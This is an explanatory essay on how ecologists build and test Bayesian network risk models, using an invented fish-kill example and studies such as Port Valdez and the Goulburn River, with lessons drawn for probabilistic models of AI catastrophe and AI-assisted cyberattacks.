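# Lessons from ecological Bayesian network risk models for quantitative models of AI catastrophe

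## Bayesian networks and ecological risk assessment

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by one-way arrows, with a probability rule for each variable. Environmental scientists have used them since the 1990s to estimate risks to rivers, coasts, fisheries and forests, often where measurements are scarce and experts have to supply some of the numbers. In late 2025, AI research groups began publishing Bayesian networks for catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. Some of these groups question their experts using a protocol that ecologists developed.

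### Nodes, arrows and tables

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and colleagues invented Bayesian networks in 1985, as Moe, Carriger and Glendell recount in *Increased Use of Bayesian Network Models Has Improved Environmental Risk Assessments* (2020). Modellers call each variable a node and its possible values states. A node for the oxygen in a bay might have two states, low and adequate, while a node for a pesticide might have four, each a band of concentrations. An arrow runs from one node, called the parent, to another that depends on it. The arrows cannot form a loop, as Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment* (2020). This limits how modellers can represent ecosystems, which are full of feedback. To show dead algae feeding the next bloom, a modeller has to draw the bay once for this month and again for the next, with the arrows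 running forward in time.

A node without parents needs only a probability for each of its states. If a node has parents, its conditional probability table lists the probabilities of its states for every combination of the parents' states.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Ecological Risk Assessment* includes a sample question about how fertilizer runoff lowers the oxygen in bays, which works well as a small network. In an invented bay in a single summer, heavy runoff has probability 0.3 and hot weather has probability 0.4. Both have an arrow into low oxygen, since runoff feeds algae whose decay uses up oxygen, and warm water holds less of it. Low oxygen has an arrow into a fish kill. No arrow joins runoff and heat, so the model treats them as independent and their probabilities multiply.

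| Heavy runoff | Hot weather | Probability of the combination | Probability of low oxygen, given the combination | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| yes | no | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.072 |
| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.084 |
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 |

The fourth column is the conditional probability table for low oxygen. The products in the last column add up to 0.273, the overall probability of low oxygen. A fish kill has probability 0.5 when oxygen is low and 0.05 when it is not, so its overall probability is 0.273 × 0.5 + 0.727 × 0.05 = 0.173. Calculating this risk took eight input probabilities: two for the causes, four for oxygen and two for the fish.

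The same eight numbers also support reasoning from effects to causes. Suppose dead fish wash up and nobody has measured the runoff. In a summer with heavy runoff, the probability of low oxygen is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56, so the probability of a fish kill is 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.302. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior probability of heavy runoff and divides by the overall probability of a kill, so seeing the dead fish raises the probability of heavy runoff from 0.3 to 0.302 × 0.3 / 0.173 = 0.52.

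If weather records show that the summer was hot, the probability of heavy runoff falls back to 0.49, because heat explains part of what happened. If measurements show low oxygen, the probability of heavy runoff is 0.62, whether or not any fish died. This last result follows from the network's structure rather than from any observation. The only path from runoff to fish runs through oxygen, so once the oxygen level is known, whether fish died adds no information about runoff.

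A manager would instead ask what happens if the farms upstream stop the runoff. Setting heavy runoff to "no" lowers the probability of a fish kill from 0.173 to 0.118. This predicts the policy's effect only if the network's arrows represent causes. If they only represent which things tend to occur together, the calculation would be the same, but advice based on it could be bad.

### Why ecologists turned to networks

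Ecological risk assessment estimates how likely human activities or other stressors are to harm some part of the environment that people value. A stressor can be a chemical, a physical disturbance such as dredging, or an introduced species. Moe and colleagues note that assessors still commonly compute a risk quotient, which is the predicted exposure to a substance divided by the concentration at which it has no effect. A quotient of 3 is worrying, but it is not a probability of harm, such as the loss of a salmon population, and it covers only one substance at a time.

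Environmental managers must often deal with several stressors at once and act with few data on most of them. A Bayesian network can combine a laboratory toxicity test, a decade of river temperatures and an expert's opinion about spawning, provided each is expressed as probabilities in a table. McCann, Marcot and Ellis (2006), in *Bayesian belief networks*, recommended the method for representing expert knowledge, comparing management options and explaining them to people outside the field. They also saw it as a way to state management hypotheses that later monitoring could test. Moe and colleagues describe a network for pesticides in French rivers as an alternative to detailed mechanistic models where data are scarce and managers must decide quickly.

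Moe and colleagues advocate for Bayesian networks, as their title shows. Their evidence of improvement is a collection of ten articles that apply or review the method, not a comparison of decisions made with and without networks. They also concede that few mainstream risk assessors had accepted the method by 2020, which they attribute to unfamiliarity.

### From ranks to probabilities

One line of this work began when a citizens' council asked Wayne Landis, an environmental toxicologist at Western Washington University, to assess Port Valdez, a fjord in Alaska with a large crude oil terminal. Landis had served on review panels for the Environmental Protection Agency's original framework, and he recalls in *Introduction to ecological risk assessment, the use of Bayesian networks* (2017) that he agreed, assuming he could simply follow existing guidance. But assessors mostly applied that guidance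 to single sites or single chemicals. Port Valdez had a plant treating tankers' ballast water, a refinery, a harbour, a city, sewage and a salmon hatchery, and its residents cared about salmon, shellfish and contamination.

*A Regional Multiple-Stressor Ecological Risk Assessment for Port Valdez, Alaska* (Wiegers, Feder, Landis and colleagues, 1997) uses the relative risk model. It divides the port into 11 areas and lists eight kinds of source and eight kinds of habitat. In each area, it gives every source and habitat a rank of 0, 2, 4 or 6. For instance, a treated discharge of more than ten million gallons a day ranks 6, and one of less than five million ranks 2. Each pair of source and habitat also gets a filter value, which is 1 if the source would release a stressor that reaches the habitat and persists there, and 0 if not. The score for a pair is the source rank times the habitat rank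 times the filter value.

In the area around the city of Valdez, accidental spills ranked 6, and the habitats were beaches (ranked 4), rocky shoreline (2) and shallow water (4). Spills could reach all three habitats, so the score for spills was 6 × (4 + 2 + 4) = 60. Shallow water was exposed to four sources that each ranked 6 (runoff, spills, fish waste and vessels), so its score was 4 × (6 + 6 + 6 + 6) = 96.

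Ranks made it possible to add up quantities measured in different units, such as the concentration of a toxic chemical and the number of invasive predators. But the resulting scores, such as 60 and 96, are not probabilities. They allow comparisons within Port Valdez, and even there it is only a convention that a rank of 4 means twice the risk of a rank of 2. The comparisons were also fairly uncertain. The mudflats and old townsite to the east of the city had the highest risk score, but when the team ran the model 20 times with ranks drawn from plausible ranges, that area came first in only a little over half of the runs.

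Wiegers and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. The first concerns interactions between effects. Chemicals in a spawning stream may leave young salmon smaller and therefore easier prey, so the combined loss exceeds the sum of the two effects. The second concerns rare catastrophes. They wrote that the model could not adequately treat events such as large oil spills, even though the port they studied exists to load oil tankers. This is the study's most important admission for anyone who hopes to apply the method to AI, because the first model in the line set aside the kind of event that the AI models are about.

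Over the next decade researchers applied the relative risk model to watersheds, forests and coasts, and added Monte Carlo analysis, running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. According to Landis (2021), in *The Origin, Development, Application, Lessons Learned, and Future Regarding the Bayesian Network*, the limits of the original approach became apparent with use, and in 2009 researchers restructured the model as a Bayesian network. The old chain from source to stressor to habitat to effect to impact was already a set of arrows without loops. Ranks became states, and conditional probability tables replaced multiplication. These tables can represent interactions that a sum of scores cannot. In the fish-kill example, the 0.8 for runoff and heat together exceeds the 0.7 from adding the two single-cause figures.

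The first published result was a network for the upper Grande Ronde watershed in Oregon, presented in *A Bayesian approach to landscape ecological risk assessment* (Ayre and Landis, 2012). It linked disturbances such as wildfire, grazing and insect outbreaks to habitats, and habitats to the resources that forest managers cared about. Every node had four states: zero, low, medium and high. According to Landis's lecture, the modeller filled in the probability tables by assigning a probability to the most likely outcome, then spreading the remainder over the other states in whatever way seemed reasonable given the available information. So the change from ranks to probabilities made the model more expressive without adding any evidence. A probability of 0.6 chosen this way rests on much the same judgement as a rank of 4 did, though it looks more like a measurement.

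Anderson and Landis (2012), in *A pilot application of regional scale risk assessment to the forestry management*, applied the older rank-based model to the same watershed, and the network drew on that work. The rank-based model put the natural fire regime at greatest risk, while the network put salmon habitat first, hunting second and the fire regime third. A manager with money for one problem would therefore have had a different priority under each model. Inputs and definitions may differ between the two, so the disagreement does not show which was wrong.

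Later networks in this line assign probabilities to concrete events. *Risk-Based Scenario Analysis and Construction Using Bayesian Networks*, by Landis and Carriger, presents one for Chinook salmon in four river basins of Washington State, where the bad outcome is a population below 500,000 fish. In the Skagit basin in winter, the risk was 67.3 percent with the pesticide chlorpyrifos in the water and 54.7 percent without it. In the Nooksack basin in summer, it was 92.4 percent with the pesticide and 89.9 percent without it. AI modellers make the same kind of comparison when they separate baseline risk, the risk without help from AI, from uplift, the increase that AI causes. In the salmon figures, the pesticide adds least where the baseline risk is highest, which is a reason to report uplift together with its baseline. Such results also transfer poorly to other settings. One lesson from a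 mercury-polluted river in Virginia, listed in *Bayesian tools to meet the challenges of uncertainty, climate change* (Landis, 2017), is that both the risk and its main drivers change with location and with the thing at risk.

In a 2021 retrospective, Landis is satisfied with the networks but critical of the science used to build them. Toxicologists had run too few exposure-response experiments, which measure how an effect grows with the dose, to fill the conditional probability tables properly. Interactions between chemicals, landscapes and populations remained poorly understood even for critical environments. Landis suggests that it might have been better to identify what risk assessment requires before setting research priorities. Ecologists learned this only after decades of experiments designed for other purposes. AI researchers are still deciding which evaluations to run, so they could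 draw the network first and then choose evaluations to fill the tables with the least data.

### Kinds of uncertainty

The 0.173 probability of a fish kill can reflect either variability in the world or lack of knowledge. In one bay, long records might show that fish die in 17.3 percent of summers, depending on the weather. In another, nobody knows whether the true frequency is 5 percent or 29.6 percent, and the assessor gives each an even chance, which also averages to 17.3 percent. The probability of a kill in any one summer is the same in both bays. But if summers are independent given the true frequency, the probability of kills in two successive summers is 3.0 percent in the first bay and 4.5 percent in the second, because a first kill there is also evidence that the higher frequency is the true one. The second assessor could also learn a great deal from a few more years of records.

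Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020), in *This Is What We Don't Know*, use the term composite probability for a single number that combines an event's frequency with uncertainty about that frequency. They object to it because decision makers can't tell from it whether they face a known frequency or a lack of knowledge. An ordinary conditional probability table, with one fixed number in each cell, doesn't separate the two. Sahlin and colleagues recommend keeping frequencies inside the network and placing a second model around it to represent uncertainty about them. The result can then be stated as, for example, "90 percent certain that the risk is below 5 percent". Pooling expert opinion raises the same problem. If one expert thinks a pest is 5 percent likely to be present and another thinks 95 percent, any figure in between hides their disagreement, which reflects poorer knowledge than if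 both had said 10 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is lack of knowledge, because there is no series of past cases from which to estimate frequencies.

Lack of knowledge about a model can take the form of parameter uncertainty or structural uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure the modeller takes as given. For example, if the probability of low oxygen when runoff and heat coincide is 0.6 rather than 0.8, the probability of a fish kill drops from 0.173 to 0.162. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which variables and arrows belong in the model. For example, hot weather might also bring a toxic alga that kills fish even when there is enough oxygen, and the model would then need an arrow from heat to fish kill. If the alga raises the probability of a kill in hot summers with adequate oxygen from 0.05 to 0.2, the overall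 probability of a kill rises to 0.206, and seeing dead fish raises the probability of heavy runoff to 0.46 instead of 0.52.

Wide intervals around the original eight numbers do not protect against this second kind of error, because every draw from them still uses a network with the same arrows. Sahlin and colleagues conclude that a single network cannot represent uncertainty about its own structure. Modellers who are unsure of the structure must build several networks and either take a weighted average of the results or show them side by side. Participants in a discussion of ecological risk published by the US National Academies agreed that uncertainties from missing knowledge are often more important than those in parameter estimates.

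## How network size limits what experts can supply

The fish-kill network needed eight probabilities. Adding wind, tides and a sewage works as further causes of low oxygen, with two states each, would add only three nodes and three arrows to the diagram, but the table for low oxygen would grow from 4 rows to 32. Every row needs a probability, and where data are scarce, an expert with limited time usually has to supply it.

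### The size of a table

The number of rows in a conditional probability table is the product of the parents' numbers of states. The probabilities in each row add up to 1, so the last follows from the others, and a child with c states has c − 1 free numbers per row. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the total as s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (c − 1), where s₁ to sₙ are the parents' numbers of states. A three-state node with four three-state parents therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rows with two free numbers each, or 162 in all.

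| Parents | Free numbers if every node has 2 states | 3 states | 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 | 500 |
| 4 | 16 | 162 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 32 | 486 | 12,500 |

Kuhnert and Hayes (2009), in *How believable is your BBN?*, describe a network with this problem. Its builders wanted to estimate the probability that a pest enters a country with imported goods, and started from a European questionnaire with five-point answers. They cut the scales to three or four states, presumably to keep the tables small. The node for the total volume of pests arriving still had five parents, with 4, 3, 3, 4 and 4 states, so its table had 576 rows. The node itself had four states, so each row needed three free probabilities, for a total of 1,728. The builders filled this table and all the others with simple estimates.

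In *Planning improvements in natural resources management*, Cain (2001) recommends asking people to imagine ten years in which a row's conditions hold, and to say in how many of those years the outcome would occur. At five minutes a row, an expert would need almost seven hours to fill in the 81-row table and 48 hours to fill in the 576-row table, and each table covers only one node. Many of the rows would describe combinations that nobody has seen, but the modeller can't leave them blank because, as McCann and colleagues caution, a Bayesian network has to be fully specified.

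Data seldom remove the need for experts, because counting frequencies requires enough recorded cases for each row of a probability table. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 69 environmental risk models that stated a source for their probabilities, of which 18 relied on experts without learning anything from data and 41 combined the two. Structured elicitation doesn't reduce the number of questions experts must answer. In the IDEA protocol, experts investigate a question, discuss it and estimate again in private before a facilitator combines their answers. This may improve each answer, but it also takes more of the experts' time. The same arithmetic applies to the networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

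### Asking for fewer numbers

The simplest remedy is to drop a parent. Removing one three-state parent cuts the table from 162 numbers to 54. If every parent seems to matter, the modeller can instead group them behind intermediate nodes, a technique called divorcing. Suppose four parents form two pairs, and each pair feeds a three-state node that summarises it. The child then has only two parents. The tables for the child and the two new nodes each have 9 rows and 18 free numbers, so the total is again 54, and no question to the experts involves more than two conditions.

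This works if the summary node captures everything about its two parents that matters to the child. Suppose a modeller of the bay merges fertiliser and pesticide runoff into a node called farm pollution. Heat makes fertiliser much more harmful, and we can assume it makes no difference to pesticide. The new table has only one row for a polluted bay in a hot summer, so its entry is a compromise that is wrong for both pollutants. Drury and colleagues sensibly advise grouping the parents that interact most with one another, but the modeller then has to know about the interactions before asking experts for the probabilities that would reveal them.

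The noisy-OR rule leaves the parents in place and restricts how they combine. Each cause, when present, has its own probability of producing the effect, regardless of which other causes are present. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so the failure probabilities multiply:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The product runs over the causes that are present, and the leak is the probability that something outside the list produces the effect. For four binary causes, experts supply five numbers (one per cause, plus the leak) instead of 16.

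The rule can fail, as it does for the bay. In the bay's table, low oxygen had a probability of 0.05 with neither cause, 0.40 with runoff alone and 0.30 with heat alone. Under noisy-OR, the probability that oxygen stays adequate when both are present is 0.60 × 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.44. Dividing by 0.95 avoids counting the leak twice, since both figures already include it. Low oxygen would then have a probability of 0.56, but the table had 0.80 because runoff and heat reinforce each other. Using noisy-OR lowers the overall probability of a fish kill only from 0.173 to 0.160, but in a summer with both causes the probability falls from 0.41 to 0.30, so a modeller who checked only the overall figure would miss the error in the summers that matter most.

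Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, reviews the evidence on how often the rule fits. Zagorecki and Druzdzel examined three existing networks and found that noisy-MAX, a version for nodes with more than two states, fitted as many as half of the tables in two of them. But a modeller with no data can't tell whether a given table is one that fits. Rohmer also cites Woudenberg and van der Gaag, who found that careless use of the rule can badly distort the output when unobserved causes have lopsided probabilities or when the elicited probabilities are small. Models of rare catastrophes are likely to have both features.

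Noisy-OR is also the wrong rule when harm requires several causes at once. An intrusion that needs a skilled operator, a working exploit and an unpatched target is closer to a logical AND. Drury and colleagues describe a rule for this case that takes only two numbers, the probability of the effect when all the causes are present and its probability otherwise. The rule therefore gives the intrusion the same probability when two of the three causes are present as when none are.

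Another approach is to ask experts for a few rows of the probability table and calculate the rest. For a child with three binary parents, Cain asks for five of the eight rows: all parents good, all parents bad, and each parent bad on its own. Suppose a good harvest has probability 0.9 when water, seed and labour are all good and 0.1 when all are bad. If only the seed is bad, the probability is 0.5, so bad seed leaves (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5 of the gap between worst and best. If only the water is short, the probability is 0.7. When seed and water are both bad but labour is good, Cain Multiplies the gap that remains after the water shortage by the seed factor, which gives 0.1 + (0.7 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.4.

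This method reduces the number of rows to elicit by more when the table is larger. A node with four three-state parents needs 10 elicited rows instead of 81. But Cain's general procedure assumes that no parent changes the effect of another, and the guidelines include an instruction to check this first. If the crop survived the drought because of the good seed, a bad harvest is nearly certain in a drought without good seed, and 0.4 is far too optimistic. Nobody asked the experts about that row, so their answers would not reveal the error.

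Other methods fill in tables from weights or fitted curves. Rohmer describes how Mkrtchyan and colleagues compared five of them on two small networks for human error. Methods that elicit each factor's influence separately, including Cain's, had trouble representing combined effects. The most flexible method, which fits curves to a few elicited rows and interpolates between them, became too demanding for large networks.

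### What the shortcuts lose

Drury and colleagues measured the loss on a table whose correct values were known. The table comes from a model of heart disease built on 205,087 health records of working adults in Spain, and it gives the probability of anxiety for 24 combinations of sex, depression, hypertension and sleep duration. For each shortcut, they used a computer search to find the version closest to that table. The averages below are their total error for each shortcut divided by 24.

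| Shortcut | Numbers needed | Average error per row, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Combine all parents into one two-state summary | 2 | 5.3 |
| Drop one parent | 12 | 2.7 |
| Treat causes as acting independently (the family that includes noisy-OR) | 9 | 2.3 |
| Group two parents | 8 | 2.1 |
| Group interacting parents, then treat the groups as independent | 14 | 1.5 |

Grouping two parents gave smaller errors than dropping one and needed fewer numbers, so a table's size is a poor guide to its accuracy. Even an error of two points could be a large fraction of the probability of anxiety, which was often low. These errors are also best cases, because the search used the true table, which an expert wouldn't have. Dropping depression added the least error, but few experts would think of removing it first from a model of anxiety. One table from one medical dataset doesn't establish a ranking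 for ecology or AI, but it does show that the loss of accuracy depends on choices that a modeller without data has to make by guessing.

### Long chains

Intermediate nodes make tables narrower but the network deeper. Rohmer cites Cain's warning that the added depth can make the final node less sensitive to the inputs. For binary nodes, this happens because link strengths multiply, where a link's strength is the change in the child's probability when its parent switches state. If A affects C only through B, the effect of A on C is the strength of the first link times the strength of the second.

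In the bay, heavy runoff raises the probability of low oxygen from 0.15 to 0.56, a shift of 0.41. Low oxygen raises the probability of a fish kill from 0.05 to 0.50, a shift of 0.45. Heavy runoff therefore raises the probability of a fish kill from 0.118 to 0.302, a shift of 0.18, which is the product of the other two shifts. In a chain of four links that each shift the probability by 0.7, the first node shifts the probability of the last by 0.7⁴ = 0.24. When nodes have more than two states, the calculation multiplies whole tables, but an extra link still can't strengthen the first node's influence.

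The dilution is sometimes real, since a pollutant that has to survive four uncertain steps before it reaches a fish should have only a weak effect on the fish. It becomes a problem when a modeller adds steps only to make the tables smaller or the diagram more detailed. An expert might judge that a cause shifts the outcome by 0.5, but give a cautious 0.7 for each of four steps when asked about them separately. The network would then contain about half the influence that the expert believes in. To preserve the 0.5, each link would need a strength of about 0.84. For a long chain in an AI threat model, a useful check is to ask the experts directly how much the first node affects the last and compare their answer with the model's.

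### Cutting quantities into states

The number of states also determines how precisely a network represents a measurement. If "hot" means above 25 degrees, the network treats a summer at 25.1 degrees the same as one at 32, and the modeller can't recover the difference later in the network. Landscape Logic's *A beginners guide to Bayesian network modelling for integrated catchment management* (2009) lists lower precision among the drawbacks of software that can't handle continuous quantities well.

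Kuhnert and Hayes show that a network's output can depend heavily on how its quantities are divided into states. Their other example concerns slipper lobsters that trawlers catch along with prawns in Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery. The network gives the probability that managers should intervene, for instance by raising the minimum legal size. This probability was 0.295 when the quantities were finely divided. When Kuhnert and Hayes reduced catch, biomass and the sustainable level to "low" and "high", it fell to 0.025 with the boundary at 4 on a logarithmic scale, and to 0.224 with the boundary at 2. The higher boundary put 99 percent of the commercial catch in the low state, so the catch node had almost no variation that could trigger intervention. In a version with only three nodes, and low, moderate and high states for the catch and the sustainable level, the probability was 0.38.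 Kuhnert and Hayes invented the input probabilities because the real project was sensitive, so none of these figures is evidence about lobsters. But moving the boundary changed the probability ninefold, and many readers of a report would never notice where the boundary had been set.

Algorithms can choose the boundaries instead. Rohmer cites a study by Nojavan and colleagues, who tested three automatic methods on a network for chlorophyll in Finnish lakes and found that none was best on every measure. When Beuzen and colleagues compared methods on coastal erosion, boundaries placed by algorithms that used the observed outcomes gave the best predictions, and boundaries set by hand came second. Someone modelling an event that has never happened has no observed outcomes to use, so of these two methods they can only set the boundaries by hand.

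Cain advises anyone setting boundaries by hand to start from the decision. A manager who cares only whether farm output is good doesn't need a "medium" state, provided everyone understands that "poor" now includes it. Some variables need replacing. Groundwater level varies so much over a catchment and a year that no single value describes it, so Cain suggests using the number of days on which wells are dry, which an expert can picture and a monitoring team can count.

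### Mathematical limits and working rules

The growth of tables, the multiplication along chains and the loss of detail inside a state all follow from probability theory, so they apply to a model of AI catastrophe as much as to a model of a fishery. The number of parents, states and layers a modeller should allow depends instead on how much expert time is available. If a team can get thirty careful answers per node, it can fill in the 27 rows needed for three parents with three states each, but not the 81 rows needed for four. Whether noisy-OR or interpolation is good enough for a given table is an empirical question that neither mathematics nor a rule of thumb can settle.

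The published guidelines are based mostly on experience. In *Good practice in Bayesian network modelling* (2012), Chen and Pollino ask for a written record of the reasoning and sources behind each node and link, and for a structure that is "parsimonious" yet captures every key process. Parsimony and full coverage conflict, and they leave the balance to the modeller's judgement. Kuhnert and Hayes argue that simple networks are easier to elicit and interpret but can miss important pathways, and that experts filling in simple tables are more likely to leave their assumptions unstated. *Causal Approach to Determining the Environmental Risks of Seabed Mining* limits its scope to keep the tables manageable. It uses as few states as possible and models only immediate deaths among three groups of seabed animals within one mining block, which leaves out slower harm and harm outside the block.

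Marcot helped write an influential set of guidelines in 2006 but still found many problems eleven years later. *Common quandaries and their practical solutions in Bayesian network modeling* (Marcot, 2017) lists the difficulties of supplying probabilities, defining variables and handling complex structures. It also lists hidden causes, correlated variables, experts whose judgements lie far from everyone else's, and overfitting, which means tuning a model so closely to known cases that it fails on new ones. Keeping tables small solves none of these problems. For example, two correlated variables can lead a modeller to count the same evidence twice even in a network of four nodes.

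*Guidelines for developing and updating Bayesian belief networks applied to ecological modeling* (Marcot, Steventon and colleagues, 2006) also grades models by how thoroughly they have been tested. The alpha model is the first working network, built from a diagram of suspected causes. Experts review it and the modellers revise it. It becomes a beta model once they have tested and calibrated it on recorded cases, and a gamma model once they have updated its structure and probabilities with new validation data. The paper's worked example predicts the capture of northern flying squirrels, for which trapping can supply the cases. Chen and Pollino describe the beta stage more leniently, as reached through formal peer review and revision. A network for an AI catastrophe with no past cases could qualify as beta under their description, but under the 2006 definition it would remain an alpha model,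 however many experts had reviewed it.

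## Sensitivity analysis and what it can show

A modeller with no recorded cases can't test a network's predictions, but can still find out what those predictions depend on. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when an input, a probability or an observation changes. It has two forms that are easy to confuse. Sensitivity to findings identifies the node whose observed state would be most informative about the outcome. An analysis of sensitivity to parameters finds the number in the model's probability tables where an error would change the output most. In the fish-kill network, oxygen is the most informative thing to measure, but the most important number to get right is the probability that fish die when there is enough oxygen.

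### What an observation would tell

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome whose states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. A fish kill with probability 0.173 has an entropy of 0.664 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation lowers that entropy. If oxygen is low, the probability of a kill is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. If oxygen is adequate, the probability is 0.05 and the entropy is 0.286 bits. Weighting these entropies by the probability of each oxygen level gives 0.273 × 1 + 0.727 × 0.286 = 0.481 bits. Observing oxygen therefore removes 0.664 − 0.481 = 0.18 bits on average, or 28 percent of the uncertainty. The same calculation gives 0.034 bits for runoff and 0.021 for heat.

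These are averages, and a single observation can leave a manager less certain than before. A manager who measures low oxygen, for example, goes from thinking a kill is fairly unlikely to thinking it is as likely as not. The measurement is useful even though it increases the entropy.

*Metrics for evaluating performance and uncertainty of Bayesian network models* (Marcot, 2012) covers both entropy reduction and variance reduction, which is the share of the outcome's variance that an observation explains. In the bay, this share is 28 percent for oxygen, 5 percent for runoff and 3 percent for heat, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters here. *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) extends the variance approach to sets of observations in large networks, where estimating the scores by random sampling could take millions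 of runs.

### Which numbers matter most

The overall probability of a kill is 0.273a + 0.727b, where a is the probability of a kill when oxygen is low and b is the probability when it is adequate. If b doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the overall probability rises by 0.727 × 0.05, from 0.173 to 0.209. Plotted against b, the overall probability is a straight line, and the same is true for every other number in the network, provided nobody has entered an observation. The slope of each line measures how much an error in that number changes the overall probability.

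| Number in the network | Value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fish kill, if oxygen is adequate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Fish kill, if oxygen is low | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Low oxygen, with neither runoff nor heat | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Heavy runoff | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Hot weather | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Low oxygen, with heat alone | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Low oxygen, with runoff alone | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Low oxygen, with runoff and heat | 0.80 | 0.05 |

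The last row has the smallest slope because runoff and heat coincide in only 12 percent of summers. An expert would probably still spend the most time on it, because it describes the dramatic case. The top row describes the majority of summers, in which nothing in the model goes wrong.

Once someone enters an observation, the line usually becomes a curve, because Bayes' rule divides one linear function by another. Rohmer gives an example from a small medical network, where the output is the probability that a patient has a brain tumour, given raised blood calcium and no coma. The uncertain entry, x, is the probability that a patient with raised calcium but no tumour falls into a coma. The output is 0.03 / (1.03 − x), which is 0.13 at the original value of x = 0.80 and 0.23 at x = 0.90. It reaches 1 at x = 1, because every patient with raised calcium but no tumour would then be in a coma.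 A straight line extended from the slope at 0.80 would badly underestimate the effect of a large increase in x.

*Parameterisation and evaluation of a Bayesian network*, by Pollino, Woodberry and colleagues, applies both kinds of analysis to a network for native fish in Australia's Goulburn River catchment. The modellers ranked nodes by mutual information and plotted how the output responded to changes in individual table entries. If a curve sloped the wrong way or covered a surprising range, they treated it as a possible error in the tables or the arrows. They spent less effort on variables that added little to the predictions. When they could not improve an influential number, they marked it as a gap for monitoring and research to fill. Water temperature and altered flow seemed to matter most at the four upstream sites, whereas turbidity, dissolved oxygen and the fish's capacity to breed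 mattered more downstream, so a single monitoring plan for the whole river would have been a poor use of money. The paper shows how the analysis changed the modellers' priorities, but not that later monitoring improved the predictions.

Changing a single entry in the Goulburn network's probability tables usually had little effect on the output, partly because the tables are large. The slope of the output with respect to an entry can't exceed the probability that the entry's row applies, so in a table with hundreds of rows, almost every entry will seem unimportant when the modeller changes it alone.

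These checks have also been awkward to run. According to *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2023), most Bayesian network software offered only minimal tools for examining a finished model's assumptions and its sensitivity to parameters.

### Varying several numbers together

Experts rarely make one isolated mistake. If an expert overestimates all four probabilities of low oxygen by 0.05, the probability of a fish kill rises by 2.3 percentage points, more than twice the rise from any one of those errors alone. Inputs can also interact. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) gives an example with three nodes in which the probability of a disease depends on two test results. Making only one test more likely to be positive hardly changes the probability of disease, but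 making both more likely to be positive raises it steeply.

Variance-based analysis gives each uncertain number a probability distribution and asks how much of the output's variance comes from each. The main-effect score, also called a Sobol index, for an input x and an output f is

S = Var(E[f | x]) / Var(f)

The numerator measures how much the output, averaged over all the other inputs, varies as x changes. A second score, the total index, also includes the interactions that involve x.

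Suppose the expert's typical error is 0.10 for the probability of a kill when oxygen is low and 0.03 when it is adequate, and the errors are independent. These two inputs then contribute (0.273 × 0.10)² and (0.727 × 0.03)² to the variance, or 61 and 39 percent of their combined contribution. The low-oxygen probability has the smaller slope but contributes more to the variance because the expert is less certain of it. The ranking therefore depends on how wide the modeller makes each distribution, and in an elicited network those widths are also judgements.

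Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli tried the method on a 15-node network learned from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the Covid-19 pandemic. They varied 55 table entries together and found a rank correlation of only about 0.5 between the slopes and the variance-based scores. The entry with the second-steepest slope had a variance-based score of almost zero. They conclude that changing one number at a time can be seriously misleading.

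That may be true in general, but this result is hard to reconcile with their set-up. They made the entries independent, gave each the same variance, and used as output a plain probability with no observations entered. That probability is linear in each entry, so the main-effect score is the squared slope times a constant, and both methods should rank the entries the same way. The disagreement may come from the computation rather than the network. The better reasons for varying inputs together are that some inputs are more uncertain than others, and that inputs can interact or share errors.

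Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among the inputs that produced it. Suppose the probability of heavy runoff in the bay doubles to 0.6 and that of hot weather doubles to 0.8. The probability of a fish kill rises from 0.173 to 0.289, an increase of 0.117. Runoff adds 0.055 if it changes first and 0.063 if it changes after the heat, because the two reinforce each other. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.059, and the value for heat is 0.057. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order:

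Shapley value of x = average over all orders of (output just after x changes − output just before)

Shapley values always add up to the total change in the model's output. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes a version in which the total is the output's variance. This version can handle correlated inputs, which standard Sobol indices can't. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies Shapley values to the logarithm of risk because its risk factors are multiplied together.

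Variance is only one way to summarise uncertainty. Borgonovo's delta index compares the output's whole distribution before and after fixing an input:

δ = ½ × E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | x)| dy ]

Here p(y) is the distribution of the output and p(y | x) is its distribution when x is known. The integral measures the area between the two curves, and the expectation averages over the possible values of x. The index is 0 if x has no effect on the output and can't exceed 1. For observations in the bay, a sum over the two outcomes replaces the integral, and the index is 0.18 for oxygen, 0.077 for runoff and 0.064 for heat.

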